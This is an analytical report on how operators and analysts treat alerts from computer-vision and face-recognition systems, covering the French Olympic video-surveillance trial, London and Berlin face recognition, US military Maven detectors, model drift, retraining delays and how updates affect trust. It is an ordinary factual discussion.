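The figures are weak evidence against the claim that Maven made strikes in Somalia safer, because the toll might have been even higher without it. They also show why the number of strikes matters as well as accuracy per strike. If better detection cut civilian deaths per strike by a third but helped to double the number of strikes, total deaths would rise by a third, and both sides could cite accurate figures.

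The US military may not have the records to tell its analysts how often computer vision detections led to strikes on the wrong people, because it may not know which strikes began with a detection. In March 2026, Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reported that a military spokesperson had said there was "no way of knowing" whether particular airstrikes had used AI. Airwars and The Independent had asked about a strike that killed Abdul Rahman Khaled Al-Rawi, whose death the military had acknowledged. *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*, Newswav's repost of The Independent's article, quotes an official who had said of operations around that time that the military was using computer vision to find possible threats.

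## How do camera operators and police officers treat automated alerts?

French police and railway staff recorded how many alerts their software raised, how many were right and how often they sent somebody to the scene. The US military apparently has no such record. A law of May 2023, passed with the 2024 Paris Olympics in mind, let the French run video analysis at large sporting and cultural events. The software could look for eight things, including people in closed areas, dangerous crowding, abandoned bags, guns and fires, but it couldn't recognise faces. Its four users were the Paris police, the national railway SNCF, the Paris metro operator RATP and the town of Cannes.

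*Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (Comité d'évaluation, 2025), the report of the trial's official evaluation committee, gives the results. Ten of the committee's 24 members represented the police, transport operators and other public bodies on the users' side, and the organisations using the software supplied nearly all the counts. The report's favourable opinions therefore call for some caution, but its unfavourable figures are more convincing because the users had no reason to invent them.

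### What the software found in Paris

| User and period | Kind of alert | Alerts | Share right | Judged relevant to operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RATP, Olympics | Person in a closed area | 1,546 | 79% | 11 |
| RATP, Olympics | Crowding | 346 | 88% | 1 |
| RATP, Olympics | Abandoned object | 193 | 22% | 2 |
| SNCF, Olympics | Abandoned object | 270 | 38% | 21 |
| Paris police, Paralympics | All kinds | 431 | 90% | 55 |

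The software was good at detecting people where they shouldn't be. At one Olympic site, committee members found that one step in the wrong direction could set off an alert. It was bad at detecting abandoned objects, which it confused with benches, bins, puddles and, more seriously, people sitting still, often homeless people. Fire detection was worse. Car headlights, illuminated signs and sunlight on fountains set off false alarms. In Cannes, the software mistook a pavement for a fallen person, and a man scratching his nose could trigger the gun alarm.

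Even correct alerts were mostly useless. Of the 102 abandoned objects that the software correctly detected for SNCF during the Olympics, 81 were cleaning equipment. The Comité d'évaluation distinguishes technical false alarms, where the software is wrong, from operational ones, where it detects what it was set to detect but nobody needs the alert, such as when a maintenance worker is on the tracks.

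The counts have gaps and at least one contradiction. SNCF reported that over 80 per cent of its 989 alerts during the Olympics were correct, which would require at least 684 correct intrusion alerts, but it reported only 660 for all six events in the trial. Perhaps staff classified maintenance workers differently at different times. Almost nobody measured how many incidents the software missed. The committee wanted staff to test it by staging intrusions and leaving bags unattended, but says the organisations rarely did so. SNCF searched its incident reports afterwards and found nothing that the software should have caught. However, the software could hardly have caught the crowding at the Gare de Lyon on 30 July, because none of the cameras set up to detect crowding had it in view.

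### What the operators did about it

Operators looked at most alerts but rarely sent anyone to respond. During the Olympics, RATP's operators passed 14 of 1,569 correct alerts to the security command post. SNCF had 1,552 alerts in 56 days and intervened seven times, six times for intruders and once for an abandoned object. One of the intruders had climbed under a locomotive on the Eurostar tracks at the Gare du Nord.

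RATP and the Paris police described the tool as more useful than the committee did. RATP claimed 62 operational interventions across the whole trial, but the committee says that operators referred 62 cases for further checks and only some led to an intervention. The Paris police said that 55 alerts during the Paralympics led the command room to take some action, while the committee credits them with one intervention that would not have happened without the software.

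The numbers were small partly because the Olympics filled Paris with police, who could see a dangerous crowd for themselves. One camera watched a side entrance where officers were already checking everybody who came in. The software was more useful at Vaires-sur-Marne, a large rowing venue with an uninhabited island, where there were no permanent patrols and drones could check an alert quickly. SNCF avoided stations with plenty of staff and stations where nobody could arrive in time.

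Most operators nonetheless liked the software. Five of SNCF's six video patrollers wanted the trials to continue, and one told the committee that false alarms didn't bother him because he could always see why they had happened. However, all the SNCF staff in the trial had volunteered for it. The Paris police were more divided, and one officer said of the technology, "It may be the future, but not the present." The force didn't compile accuracy statistics during the Olympics, on the grounds that officers had not yet taken up the tool properly.

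People can want another trial of the software without depending on it to find intruders. The metro staff who escalated so few alerts may also have trusted them, because a correct alert about something like a cleaner's bucket needs no response.

### From the Olympics to 2030

The committee said the trial could not show whether AI should be used in public video surveillance. Parliament's reports reached broadly the same conclusion. According to a Sénat report, the trial had not allowed a real assessment. An Assemblée nationale report said it was too early to judge and gave that as a reason to extend the trial.

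According to La Quadrature du Net (2025), which campaigns against the technology, the first attempt to extend the trial failed in April 2025, when the Constitutional Council ruled that the amendment had nothing to do with the transport security bill it was attached to. Legislators later renewed the scheme until 2027, citing the 2030 Winter Olympics. According to La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), a wider security law then extended it to 2030. That law also covers the surroundings of buildings and public places especially exposed to terrorism or serious violence. Authorisations there last up to three months, and officials can renew them while the threat lasts.

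Laurent Nuñez headed the Paris police during the trial and sat on the users' side of the evaluation committee. In September 2024 he told members of parliament that he was personally strongly in favour of renewal, and he was interior minister when the 2026 law passed. The programme is still officially an experiment, but La Quadrature du Net says it is unclear whether the committee will continue. Everyday use would be a fairer test than the Olympics if someone counts the alerts.

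### Berlin and Mannheim

German officials also decided to expand face recognition before the evidence from its trial was available. From 2017 the interior ministry, the federal police and the railway tested the technology on volunteers at Berlin's Südkreuz station. FIfF (2018), a German association of computer professionals, reports that Thomas de Maizière, then interior minister, extended the test to July 2018 and announced plans for a nationwide rollout. The detailed results were still unpublished when the test ended.

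The ministry later said that the systems had recognised people more than 80 per cent of the time, with false alarms for fewer than one passer-by in 1,000. The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, replied that the best single system had averaged 68.5 per cent and that the ministry had reached its figure by combining three. If any of the three can raise an alert, they will find more wanted people than one system would, but they will also raise more false alarms. The club put the false alarm rate at 0.67 per cent. With about 90,000 passengers, that would mean some 600 false alarms a day. The ministry's rate would mean fewer than 90, though even 90 would keep a police team busy. The test measured the software, using volunteers in place of wanted people, so it can't show how officers would have treated the alerts.

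Mannheim's trial is closer to the French one. Since 2018, police there have worked with the Fraunhofer research institute IOSB on software that represents people as stick figures and looks for blows, kicks and falls. An officer in the control room then decides whether to send a patrol. This task is harder than spotting somebody on a railway line, because a hug and a scuffle can involve similar movements. Judging how the officers treat these alerts would require counts of alerts, errors and patrols like those from France.

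### An alarm every 28 seconds

The control room in Cannes got too many alerts during the 2024 film festival. Its software raised 37,194 over twelve days, or one every 28 seconds on average. One municipal police officer at a time was on duty, day and night, to deal with them.

The officers dealt with 25,639 alarms and left 11,555 untouched, nearly a third of the total. On average, they had at most 40 seconds per handled alarm to look at the picture and fill in a manual log. None of the alarms required anyone to go to the scene. An alarm for a real gunman could have been among the 11,555, or near the back of a queue behind hundreds of false ones. Responses can therefore slow without any loss of trust, because even an officer who takes every alarm seriously will fall behind if checking each one takes more than 40 seconds on average.

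The officers, though, called the system unsustainable and "discouraging", and the town concluded that it had occupied staff who would have been more useful elsewhere. The committee says that too many false alarms make operators lose confidence, and it also reports some discouragement among the Paris police.

Operators who can't keep up with alerts will try to silence them. SNCF's staff wanted to switch off the analysis on cameras that kept raising false alarms, but could do so only with a representative of the interior ministry present. The committee thought a pause button would have helped. However, an operator who pauses the analysis on a camera for ten minutes because of a cleaning crew may forget to turn it back on.

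Managers can do much the same through the settings. They often set the crowding alert to trigger only when more than ten people are packed at over five per square metre, and it detected nothing during the film festival. RATP set the speed threshold for crowd movements so high that it received no such alerts during the Olympics. SNCF reported 100 per cent precision for crowding, but this was based on five gatherings. These settings spare operators needless interruptions and make the software look accurate, but they may also prevent alerts in the early stages of a crush, when they would be most useful.

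In Cannes, raising the threshold seems to have worked. At later events that year, including a marathon and a Christmas market, officers received fewer false alarms and said the remaining ones made more sense. The software now detected toy guns and also soldiers' rifles, which it had missed at the festival. Officers went to the scene for only one alert, which was for a blunt katana that somebody had won at a fairground stall.

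The town also chose lower cameras, replaced the manual log with an electronic one, gave officers several screens so they could do other work, and had the supplier on call. The officers went from strong doubts to satisfaction, but because of these other changes, nobody can say how much the threshold contributed. The model did not learn from use, and the Comité d'évaluation attributes the improvement over the trial mainly to people setting it up and using it better.

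False alarms don't always have this effect on working operators. In 2009 Christopher Wickens and colleagues examined 495 collision warnings that air traffic controllers had received at five US centres. Nearly half were false, yet controllers at the centres with more false warnings were no more likely to ignore a warning or respond late. This differs from the laboratory results on false alarms described earlier. Controllers are already watching the aircraft involved, so checking a warning probably takes only a glance. The French operators had to do much more work because the software displayed the type of event it had detected but didn't mark it on the picture. They had to search the image and sometimes other cameras to find the cause.

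### Stopped in London

Face recognition produces far fewer alerts, and officers are much more willing to act on them. In *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial*, Fussey and Murray (2019) described six deployments they observed alongside officers in the control room and on the street. The software raised 42 alerts that the researchers could assess. Officers in the control room rejected 16 as not credible and decided to stop the people flagged in the other 26. Four of those people disappeared into the crowd. Officers stopped the remaining 22, of whom the software had correctly identified eight and misidentified 14.

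Davies (2019), in *Over 80% of facial recognition suspects flagged by London's Met Police*, reported for ABC News that 81 per cent of the people flagged were innocent. The evidence doesn't fully support this claim, because 20 of the 34 unconfirmed alerts involved people whose identity nobody checked, either because officers had rejected the match or because they lost sight of the person. Among those whose identity officers did check, 64 per cent were the wrong person, which is still a high error rate.

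The same numbers give a rough measure of how much human review helped. Leaving out the four people who got away, the software made 30 mistakes if all 16 rejected matches were wrong. Officers caught those 16 on the screen but stopped the wrong person in the other 14 cases, nearly half of the total. On that assumption, their review raised the share of matches that were right from 21 to 36 per cent. This is the most favourable reading, because some of the rejected people may really have been on the list.

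Fussey and Murray saw that officers tended to presume they should intervene when they received an alert. Officers were supposed to assess each match for themselves, but the alert had already given them a reason to stop someone. Similarly, the officers who stopped Shaun Thompson in 2024 acted on an alert they doubted.

### Does a second look catch the errors?

London's more recent figures look much better, but they are weak evidence of how well reviewers judge alerts. In the year to September 2025, an officer who believed every alert without looking would have been right more than 99 per cent of the time. None of that year's false alerts led to an arrest, so somebody noticed each mistake, though perhaps only when the person produced identification in the street.

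Such accurate software also gives officers little practice at spotting mistakes. If one alert in 200 is false, a team that receives 14 alerts per deployment, as at Tottenham Court Road in April 2026, would see a false alert about once every 14 deployments, with many correct alerts in between.

People are also not especially good at matching unfamiliar faces. In 2015 David White and colleagues tested Australian passport officers on a task they did at work, checking lists of possible matches from face-recognition software. The officers made errors about half the time and did no better than untrained students. Specialist examiners made errors about 20 percentage points less often. These lists are harder than most street alerts, because the software fills them with the most similar faces it can find, whether or not the right person is there. Still, the result suggests that brief training and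 holding the job are not enough to make someone reliable at checking matches.

A reviewer who knows the software's answer may also not give an independent opinion. John Howard and colleagues found in 2020 that people were more likely to judge that two faces belonged to the same person when told that an algorithm had already matched them. SNCF had this kind of influence in mind when it said it didn't want the software to mark the cause of an alert on the screen, preferring its staff to analyse the picture themselves. RATP would have liked the marks. A mark saves time but also steers the operator towards the software's interpretation.

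Reviewers have made more serious mistakes after the event, when detectives run a crime scene photograph through a database. The Washington Post reported in January 2025 that 15 US police departments had arrested people after a face recognition match, with no independent evidence linking them to the crime. Unlike reviewers watching a moving crowd, these detectives had time to check an alibi or look for other evidence, but didn't. The newspaper was looking for failures, so its count can't be used to estimate how often they happen, but the cases show that more time doesn't guarantee a better review.

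### Why ignore one alert and obey another?

Staff acted less often on alerts from the most accurate software than on those from a less accurate system. During the Olympics, three-quarters of RATP's alerts were correct, but its operators passed fewer than one in a hundred to the command post. In the London trials, at most two-thirds of the alerts could have been correct, but officers tried to stop 62 per cent of the people flagged.

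The frequency of alerts explains part of this. Alerts came about every 28 minutes at Tottenham Court Road and every 28 seconds in Cannes, so operators in Cannes could not give each one as much attention as officers in London could. But SNCF had only about 28 alerts a day, spread over several operators, and still rarely sent anyone. Too many alerts can explain why people stop looking at them, but not why people look and then decide to do nothing.

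That decision depends more on what a correct alert is worth. Let *p* be the chance that an alert is right, *B* the benefit of acting on a right one and *C* the cost of acting on a wrong one. Acting makes sense when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or

$$p > \frac{C}{B + C}$$

For a wanted person, *B* is large. If an officer thinks the benefit of catching one is four times the harm of a mistaken stop, a 20 per cent chance is enough to justify a stop. For a cleaner on the tracks, *B* is zero, so no level of accuracy would justify sending a patrol. The French operators were not necessarily ignoring good alerts, because only 11 of RATP's 1,546 intrusion alerts concerned something that mattered to its operations. For practical purposes, *p* was below 1 per cent.

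Time pressure can make people more or less likely to act on an alert. A person in a crowd will be gone in seconds, as four of the people in London were, so an officer with doubts has a reason to stop the person first and check afterwards. On a railway, an alert that someone is crossing the tracks can be worthless if the nearest guard is five minutes away, because the guard would arrive too late.

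The burden of checking also falls on different people. A French operator had to search several screens and, in the Paris command room, keep a separate spreadsheet of alarms. Sending a patrol for nothing would also waste colleagues' time. A London officer can check a match by asking for identification, which takes a few minutes. The person stopped loses the same time and may also suffer embarrassment, fear or worse. If an officer counts only the police time, *C* is small and a weak match seems good enough. If *C* is raised to three times *B* to include the harm to the person stopped, the officer would need to be more than 75 per cent sure.

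This explanation fits the pattern, but the evidence can't separate it from other possible explanations. Face-recognition teams stand near the camera with little to do except respond to its alerts, while French operators were watching stations already full of police. The watch list also gives an officer a name and a reason for the stop, which an alert about an unattended suitcase does not. A better test would be to give the same officers equally accurate alerts and vary who has to check them.

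## How do models go out of date, and why are they not replaced sooner?

The software in the French trial did not learn from use, which is normal for a deployed detector. Engineers train a model, somebody approves it, and it then applies the same calculation to every picture until engineers replace it. The model can perform worse when an army repaints its vehicles, snow falls, or the drone gets a new camera. Engineers call this drift.

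### What changes after training

*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of large general-purpose models, divides such changes into three kinds. Let *x* be an image and *y* its correct label. In covariate shift, the mix of images, *p(x)*, changes, but each image keeps the same correct label. In label shift, the mix of objects, *p(y)*, changes, but each kind of object looks the same. In concept shift, the correct label for a given image, *p(y|x)*, changes.

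Snow, summer leaves, unfamiliar terrain, a new camera or a new viewing angle canIt cause covariate shift. If a drone flies twice as high with the same lens, a truck that was forty pixels long shrinks to twenty and covers a quarter of the area in the image. Label shift happens when the front line moves and tanks fill a district that used to contain mostly farm lorries. Concept shift usually comes from changed behaviour or deception. If an army starts to move ammunition in civilian lorries, or parks inflatable tanks in a field, the correct label for the same picture can change.

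The remedies also differ. New training pictures help with snow, and a new threshold may be enough if only the mix of objects has changed. But if a decoy looks exactly like a tank at the camera's resolution, more pictures from that camera won't help the model tell them apart, and the analyst needs something else, such as an infrared sensor that shows whether the engine is warm.

An opponent can cause drift cheaply. In 2023 Russia began laying car tyres across the wings of parked bombers. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that many computer vision models had difficulty recognising an aircraft covered this way. A person can still see that it is a bomber. Pierson thinks the problem is worst in targeting, where the fine-grained labels need constant updating as opponents modify their equipment.

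### From the desert to the snow

Maven's engineers faced several of these changes in the programme's first five years. Katrina Manson told The Wire China that models that had become good enough in deserts could recognise almost nothing in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was mostly green. Accuracy fell to 30 per cent or lower. In Ukraine in 2022, the models failed on tanks and on anything in snow, and detection scores dropped to between 10 and 30 per cent. The models also could not tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off, so analysts could not use them to assess battle damage.

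Manson's 2024 Bloomberg article, *AI Warfare Is Already Here*, reported that soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for Maven. In snow, Maven's figure fell below 30 per cent. These figures don't include the soldiers' accuracy in snow, which also makes the task harder for people, so the gap in snow could be wider or narrower than the overall gap of about 24 points. They also don't show how often the soldiers or Maven mistook something else for a tank.

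Having any human baseline was an improvement. Manson told The Wire China that the Maven team had struggled to judge its algorithms partly because nobody had measured how well people did the same job. The team also objected to comparing software with people, since software could search far more territory and pass what it found to a person to check. NGA's claim to match or exceed human performance could be true of newer models, or of some objects and places, without contradicting the Bloomberg figures.

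A model that fails in January because of snow may work again by May without an update, then fail again in December. An analyst who learned in August how much to trust the software would trust it too much for several months of every year, and a test in July would not reveal the problem.

More data has helped at sea, but only to a limited extent. In 2023 the US military began a large effort to collect pictures of Chinese vessels, and its software can now recognise a Chinese destroyer, at least in a demonstration. But Manson reports that accuracy is still lower than anyone would want. Some of the boats that carry the software have only one camera, and a drop of spray on the lens can interrupt tracking.

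### How an average hides a failure

Mean average precision can hide a failure on one class, and overall recall can hide it even better, because a rare class counts for less. If class *k* makes up a share *w_k* of the objects and the software finds a share *r_k* of them, then

$$\text{overall recall} = \sum_k w_k\, r_k$$

Suppose a test contains 980 ordinary vehicles and 20 missile launchers, and a detector finds 90 per cent of each. The enemy then changes its camouflage, and the detector finds only four launchers instead of 18. Overall recall drops from 90 to 88.6 per cent, which a manager might attribute to chance. If engineers have meanwhile raised recall on ordinary vehicles by two points, overall recall rises to 90.6 per cent, so the monthly report shows an improvement.

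Scores for small classes are unstable, which limits the obvious solution of reporting each class separately. With 20 launchers, one more miss lowers recall by five percentage points. *Chaos Is a LADDER* (2026) describes the same problem in a benchmark of wildlife photographs, where some camera locations have so few pictures that a single error can dominate the score for the worst location.

### Testing on later years

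The best public measurements of how models for overhead imagery go out of date come from pictures of ordinary buildings and land. FMoW-WILDS is a benchmark, a shared test for comparing models. According to *OT on the Map* (2026), it contains 523,846 satellite images from 2002 to 2018. The model must identify which of 62 kinds of place each image shows, such as an airport or a hospital. Researchers train on images from before 2013, test on images from 2016 onwards, and report accuracy overall and in the region where the model does worst.

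When Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced the benchmark in 2021, their standard model was right on 53 per cent of the later images overall and 32 per cent in the worst region. By March 2025 the highest worst-region score on the public leaderboard was 51.8 per cent, which *Latent Domain Modeling Improves Robustness to Geographic Shifts* (2025) reported beating. In November 2026, *Proposal2Adapter* reported 58.95 per cent overall and 46.48 per cent in the worst region. The methods adapt to new regions in different ways, so the lower worst-region figure doesn't mean that the field has gone backwards. A rival method in the same paper, DA-MergeLoRA, did better in the worst region but worse overall, so a buyer who looked only at the overall score would choose the weaker method for an analyst assigned to that region.

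A fall in accuracy on later years doesn't prove that the model has aged, because the later pictures may simply be harder. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, separate the two by comparing the old model with one that engineers trained on the later year. Let *A(t, τ)* be the accuracy of a model trained on year *t* and tested on year *τ*. Their ratio is

$$g(t,\tau) = \frac{A(t,\tau)}{A(\tau,\tau)}$$

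Suppose a model from 2010 scores 70 per cent on images from 2010 and 56 per cent on images from 2016, a drop of 14 points. If a model trained on 2016 images scores 60 per cent on images from that year, *g* is 0.93, and retraining would recover only four of the 14 points.

Iovine and colleagues also measured how many years a model lasts before *g* falls below a chosen tolerance. They tested models that engineers kept updating with each year's satellite images, stopping the updates at ten different points. The models lasted between four and six years, 5.1 on average. The test ended at six years, so some may have lasted longer.

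The five-year figure depends on a tolerance of 0.6. If a freshly trained model scored 60 per cent, the old one would count as stable until it fell below 36 per cent. Few commanders would accept that. Iovine and colleagues mention 0.9 as another possible tolerance, under which a model would presumably last less time. Hospitals and airports also change slowly, and nobody disguises them. The five-year figure is better read as a generous upper estimate for slow-changing subjects than as the service life of a military detector.

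The model with the best current score may also lose the most accuracy over time. In *Drift Happens* (2026), the models that scored highest on their own training period lost the most on later years, up to 13.9 points. The paper's explanation is that the features that best separate the classes in one period are also the most specific to it. Those tests used photographs of people, whose hairstyles and clothes change, so the size of the loss doesn't carry over to vehicles. The ranking of models could well change in the same way, though, and a buyer could check by testing candidate models on imagery from several years.

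### Would an analyst notice?

A sudden collapse in a model's accuracy is hard to miss. In the first weeks of the war in Ukraine, newspapers published satellite pictures of a long column of Russian vehicles heading for Kyiv, so software that failed to mark those tanks was obviously wrong.

Gradual ageing is much harder to notice, particularly when it causes misses. Suppose there are 100 trucks in an area, and the software finds 90 of them and raises ten false alarms. The enemy then puts new netting on half the trucks, and the software misses all of those. It now finds 45 trucks and still raises ten false alarms. Recall has halved, but precision has fallen only from 90 to 82 per cent. The analyst sees fewer detections, most of them still correct, and may well report that the enemy has withdrawn half its trucks.

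Trust may therefore hardly respond when a model's ageing causes misses, but track the ageing fairly well when it causes false alarms, because users notice false alarms, as they did in Somalia.

The confidence score often gives no warning either. Many classifiers compute raw outputs *z* for a fixed list of classes and convert them to scores that add up to one:

$$\text{score}_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

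If the raw outputs for tank, truck and car are 5, 1 and 0, the score for "tank" is 0.98. Suppose a vehicle of a new type produces weaker evidence for every class, with outputs of 3, −1 and −2. The score for "tank" is still 0.98, because it depends only on the differences between the outputs. Some detectors use other formulas or include a class for background, and scores often do fall on unfamiliar images, but an analyst can't rely on that.

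### Monitoring without fresh labels

Software might detect drift that analysts can't see. An organisation can compare incoming images with the training images, for instance by brightness or sharpness. This shows that the images have changed, but not whether the change affects the model's accuracy. Snow would set off such a monitor, and so might a harmless change in how a satellite company processes its pictures. The monitor might miss tyres on a bomber's wings because they alter only a tiny part of the scene.

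Another approach is to flag individual images that look unlike anything in training, but it has not worked well on satellite images. In *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025), these methods stayed close to the baseline on the FMoW satellite images. Across the wider set of tests, models that classified images more accurately were not necessarily better at flagging unfamiliar ones.

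Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025), in *Suitability Filter*, instead estimate the accuracy itself. They take signals from the model's output, such as its highest score and how widely it spreads its scores over the classes. From a set of labelled images they learn how those signals relate to being right, which gives an estimated probability of being correct for any new image. They then average these probabilities over the new, unlabelled images and over a labelled test set, and check whether

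$$\bar{p}_{\text{new}} \ge \bar{p}_{\text{test}} - m$$

where *m* is the largest drop the user will accept. If a statistical test supports the inequality, the filter returns "suitable". Otherwise it returns "inconclusive". This puts the burden of proof in the right place, since the filter assumes that the model has become worse until the data indicate otherwise.

On the FMoW images, which differ from the training set in year and region, the filter detected every drop in accuracy of more than 3 per cent. This is a strong result, but the estimates depend on the signals keeping the same relationship to correctness on the new images. Pouget and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can guarantee this without further assumptions about how the images have changed. An opponent who builds a convincing decoy is trying to break that relationship. The filter also evaluates a classifier, which labels every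 image, whereas a detector that misses a truck under netting produces no box and therefore no score to include in the average.

The number of detections can help, but it is ambiguous for the reason the netted trucks were: fewer boxes could mean fewer trucks. To settle the question, somebody has to label recent images by hand, and for rare objects this takes a great deal of work. To estimate a recall of about 80 per cent to within five points either way, testers need roughly

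$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2}{0.05^2} \approx 246$$

real objects. If one tile in 500 contains a launcher, they would have to examine about 123,000 randomly chosen tiles to find that many. They could look only where launchers are likely to be, which is far quicker, but would then learn the recall for those places. Unmonitored ground, where a surprise is most dangerous, would stay unmeasured.

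### Why retraining takes so long

Retraining can be quick once someone has obtained and labelled the images. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), a podcast interview, Manson describes how officers working on Ukraine called Microsoft and Amazon to demand better algorithms and had them retrained overnight. They gathered more satellite imagery and used the column outside Kyiv as training material. Scores began to recover, but Manson told The Wire China that this took time, and that delay harms an army most in the opening days of a war.

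Secrecy often delays the first of those steps. The most useful pictures of a new missile launcher are likely to be classified, and Pierson writes that classification rules routinely keep developers from the data they need for retraining. Different agencies also hold imagery in separate compartments, and moving it between networks is slow. The problem may grow as the government relies more on industry. NGA's deputy director, Brett Markham, said in May 2026 that the agency had neither the time nor the expertise to build the most advanced models from scratch, according to SpaceNews' *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence*. Companies can train on commercial satellite pictures, but these may not show the objects that matter most or come from the sensors that matter most.

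Some of the delay has come from a lack of usable video. Maven's founders had access to several years of old drone video, but it was stored in cupboards in a form they could not feed into current systems. Much of their early work was getting permission from other units to collect new footage.

Someone then has to label the data. Maven first used volunteers from the armed services, but their work was inconsistent, and some became so fed up that they scrawled expletives on the images. The commercial firms that followed had mixed success. In 2024, NGA announced a call to industry for labelling worth more than $700 million, according to Breaking Defense's *NGA slates $700M for AI data labeling; launches standard model push* (2024). For comparison, a news report quoted on NGA's website put global spending on data labelling in 2022 at about $800 million.

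Money doesn't remove the shortage of experts who can label the images. Almost anyone can draw a box around a car, but few people can tell two types of tank apart in a blurred picture, and those who can are usually the analysts whose time the software is meant to save. The labels must also cover negative examples, which are pictures of things that only look like the target.

Pierson argues that foundation models, large models trained on broad collections of data, have already reduced the need for purpose-made labels. They probably have for common objects, but the FMoW results are a reason for caution about other objects, since several of the methods tested there build on foundation models and still get about two images in five wrong. Testing a model also requires new labels, even if training it does not.

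### Approve the model or approve the retraining?

The last delay comes after the new model is ready. Pierson complains that the US government buys AI as if it were ordinary software that stays the same after delivery. Officials test and approve one version, and any later version needs another review. Because opponents keep adapting, this process ensures that analysts will eventually work with an obsolete model. Pierson wants officials to authorise computer vision as a "living capability" instead, with retraining, updates and performance monitoring written into the original approval. Pierson also wants the government to build permanent facilities for labelling and testing, and to have one accountable official enforce common benchmarks.

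The US Food and Drug Administration has set a precedent in medicine by letting makers of AI-enabled devices submit a plan for future changes along with the device. The plan sets out what the maker may change, how it will retrain and test each new version, and what could go wrong. If the agency authorises the plan, the maker can release the updates it covers without a new application. However, the limits are narrow, and the maker must still test every update.

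One reason to retest a retrained model is that training on new material can overwrite what a network learned earlier. Training on Ukrainian snow might raise recall on tanks there from 20 to 70 per cent but lower it in the desert from 85 to 60, leaving a command in the Middle East worse off with the update. The new labels may also be wrong, especially if people made them in a hurry. And analysts who have learned one version's faults may not expect the next version's. Pierson accepts part of this case for retesting, writing that models for targeting need validation across sensors, conditions and time.

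How much testing is worth its delay depends on a few quantities. Suppose a good update would improve recall by *g* points, and testing takes *D* days. There is a chance *q* that the update is bad, in which case it would lower recall by *L* points for *T* days before anybody noticed. If the test catches every bad update, testing is worthwhile when

$$q\,L\,T > (1-q)\,g\,D$$

With *g* at 20 points, *q* at 10 per cent, *L* at 30 points and *T* at 60 days, the left side is 180 and the right side is 18 for each day of testing. A test is therefore worth it if it takes less than ten days, but not if it takes three months. These numbers are invented and cover only recall, whereas a bad update might also mark civilians as targets. *T* matters particularly because misses can go unnoticed for a long time, so an organisation with poor monitoring has more reason to test first. Advance approval is safest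 where fresh labels arrive quickly. Classified, poorly labelled imagery slows retraining and also makes a bad update hard to spot.

The two positions are therefore more similar than they seem. A fixed set of automated tests, with results broken down by class, terrain and sensor, could be run on every new version in hours and would meet most of the reasons for retesting. It is harder to agree on who may release a version that passes, and on whether a test set compiled last year is still adequate, since an out-of-date model would pass an out-of-date test.

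### What NGA's accreditation covers

NGA (2024) announced its pilot scheme for approving models, called Accreditation of GEOINT AI Models (AGAIM). DefenseScoop (2024) reported that the agency's director, Frank Whitworth, presented it to reporters as a new government standard for assessing how robust and reliable computer vision models are. According to the agency's announcement, accreditation evaluates "the methodology and robustness of a program's model development and test procedures".

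That wording describes a review of how a team builds and tests its models, not a measurement of one model's accuracy. Such a review can find problems that an accuracy score would hide, such as test images that are too similar to the training set. It is less useful to an analyst who wants to know how often the model's boxes are right over a snowy forest. The announcement lists greater trustworthiness and faster adoption among the scheme's benefits but gives no minimum accuracy, and an analyst could easily take "accredited" to mean more than it does.

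In 2026 the agency opened the scheme to companies through a computer vision model accreditation campaign. SpaceNews describes a 90-day process to validate algorithms for national security use. SpaceWatch.Global's *GEOINT 2026* (2026) gives 21 July as the closing date, so if the whole campaign lasted 90 days, it began around 22 April. Accreditation could help companies compete for government contracts, because buyers would regard their models as vetted for operational use.

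The 2024 announcement and these two reports of the campaign do not explain what happens when a company retrains an accredited model. If accreditation applies to the development and test procedures, as the announcement's wording suggests, a new version produced by the same procedures could reasonably keep it. That would be close to what Pierson wants. If it applies to the model, as the talk of accredited models in contract competitions suggests, each new version might need another review, and companies would have a commercial reason not to update an accredited model. If every retrained version had needed a 90-day review, one finished on the first day of Russia's invasion would have reached analysts on 25 May 2022, more than seven weeks after Russian troops had left the Kyiv region.

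## What happens to trust when a model is updated?

When analysts receive a better model, they still have the habits they formed with the old one. They believe they know which detections to accept and which to check. The new model can be more accurate overall and still make errors in cases that analysts no longer check.

### Five new errors

Suppose an analyst works through 100 images with version one of a detector, which is wrong on ten of them. All ten show vehicles under trees, and the analyst has learned to check images like these. Version two gets nine of the ten right, but it is wrong on five images of vehicles in the shadow of buildings, which version one got right.

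| Images | Version one | Version two | What the analyst does | Uncaught errors, version one | Uncaught errors, version two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Wrong | Right | Checks | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Wrong | Wrong | Checks | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | Right | Wrong | Accepts | 0 | 5 |
| 85 | Right | Right | Accepts | 0 | 0 |

Accuracy rises from 90 to 94 per cent, but if the analyst's habits stay the same, uncaught errors rise from none to five and the analyst keeps checking nine images that no longer need checking.

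The damage depends on how well the analyst knew version one. An analyst who accepted everything would have let through ten errors before the update and six after, so the new version would help. One who checked everything would catch all the errors with either version. The update hurts an analyst whose trust was well calibrated, because it makes the detailed knowledge behind that trust out of date.

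### A game with an assistant called Marvin

In *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested this on crowd workers. Their workshop paper, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), describes the same experiments. The workers decided whether objects on an imaginary assembly line were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. Accepting correct advice earned them 4 cents, and accepting wrong advice lost them 16. They could instead ask for a perfect answer, which earned nothing. The researchers set the true answers at random, so workers couldn't get better at spotting defects and could only learn where Marvin went wrong, for example on blue squares.

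Marvin was right 80 per cent of the time at first. Halfway through the 150 objects, the researchers switched to a version that was right 85 per cent of the time. For one group, the update was compatible with what they had learned. For example, Marvin might now fail only on small blue squares instead of all blue squares. For a second group, the new version failed on some objects that Marvin had previously got right. For a third, it made fewer errors, but on the same kinds of objects as before.

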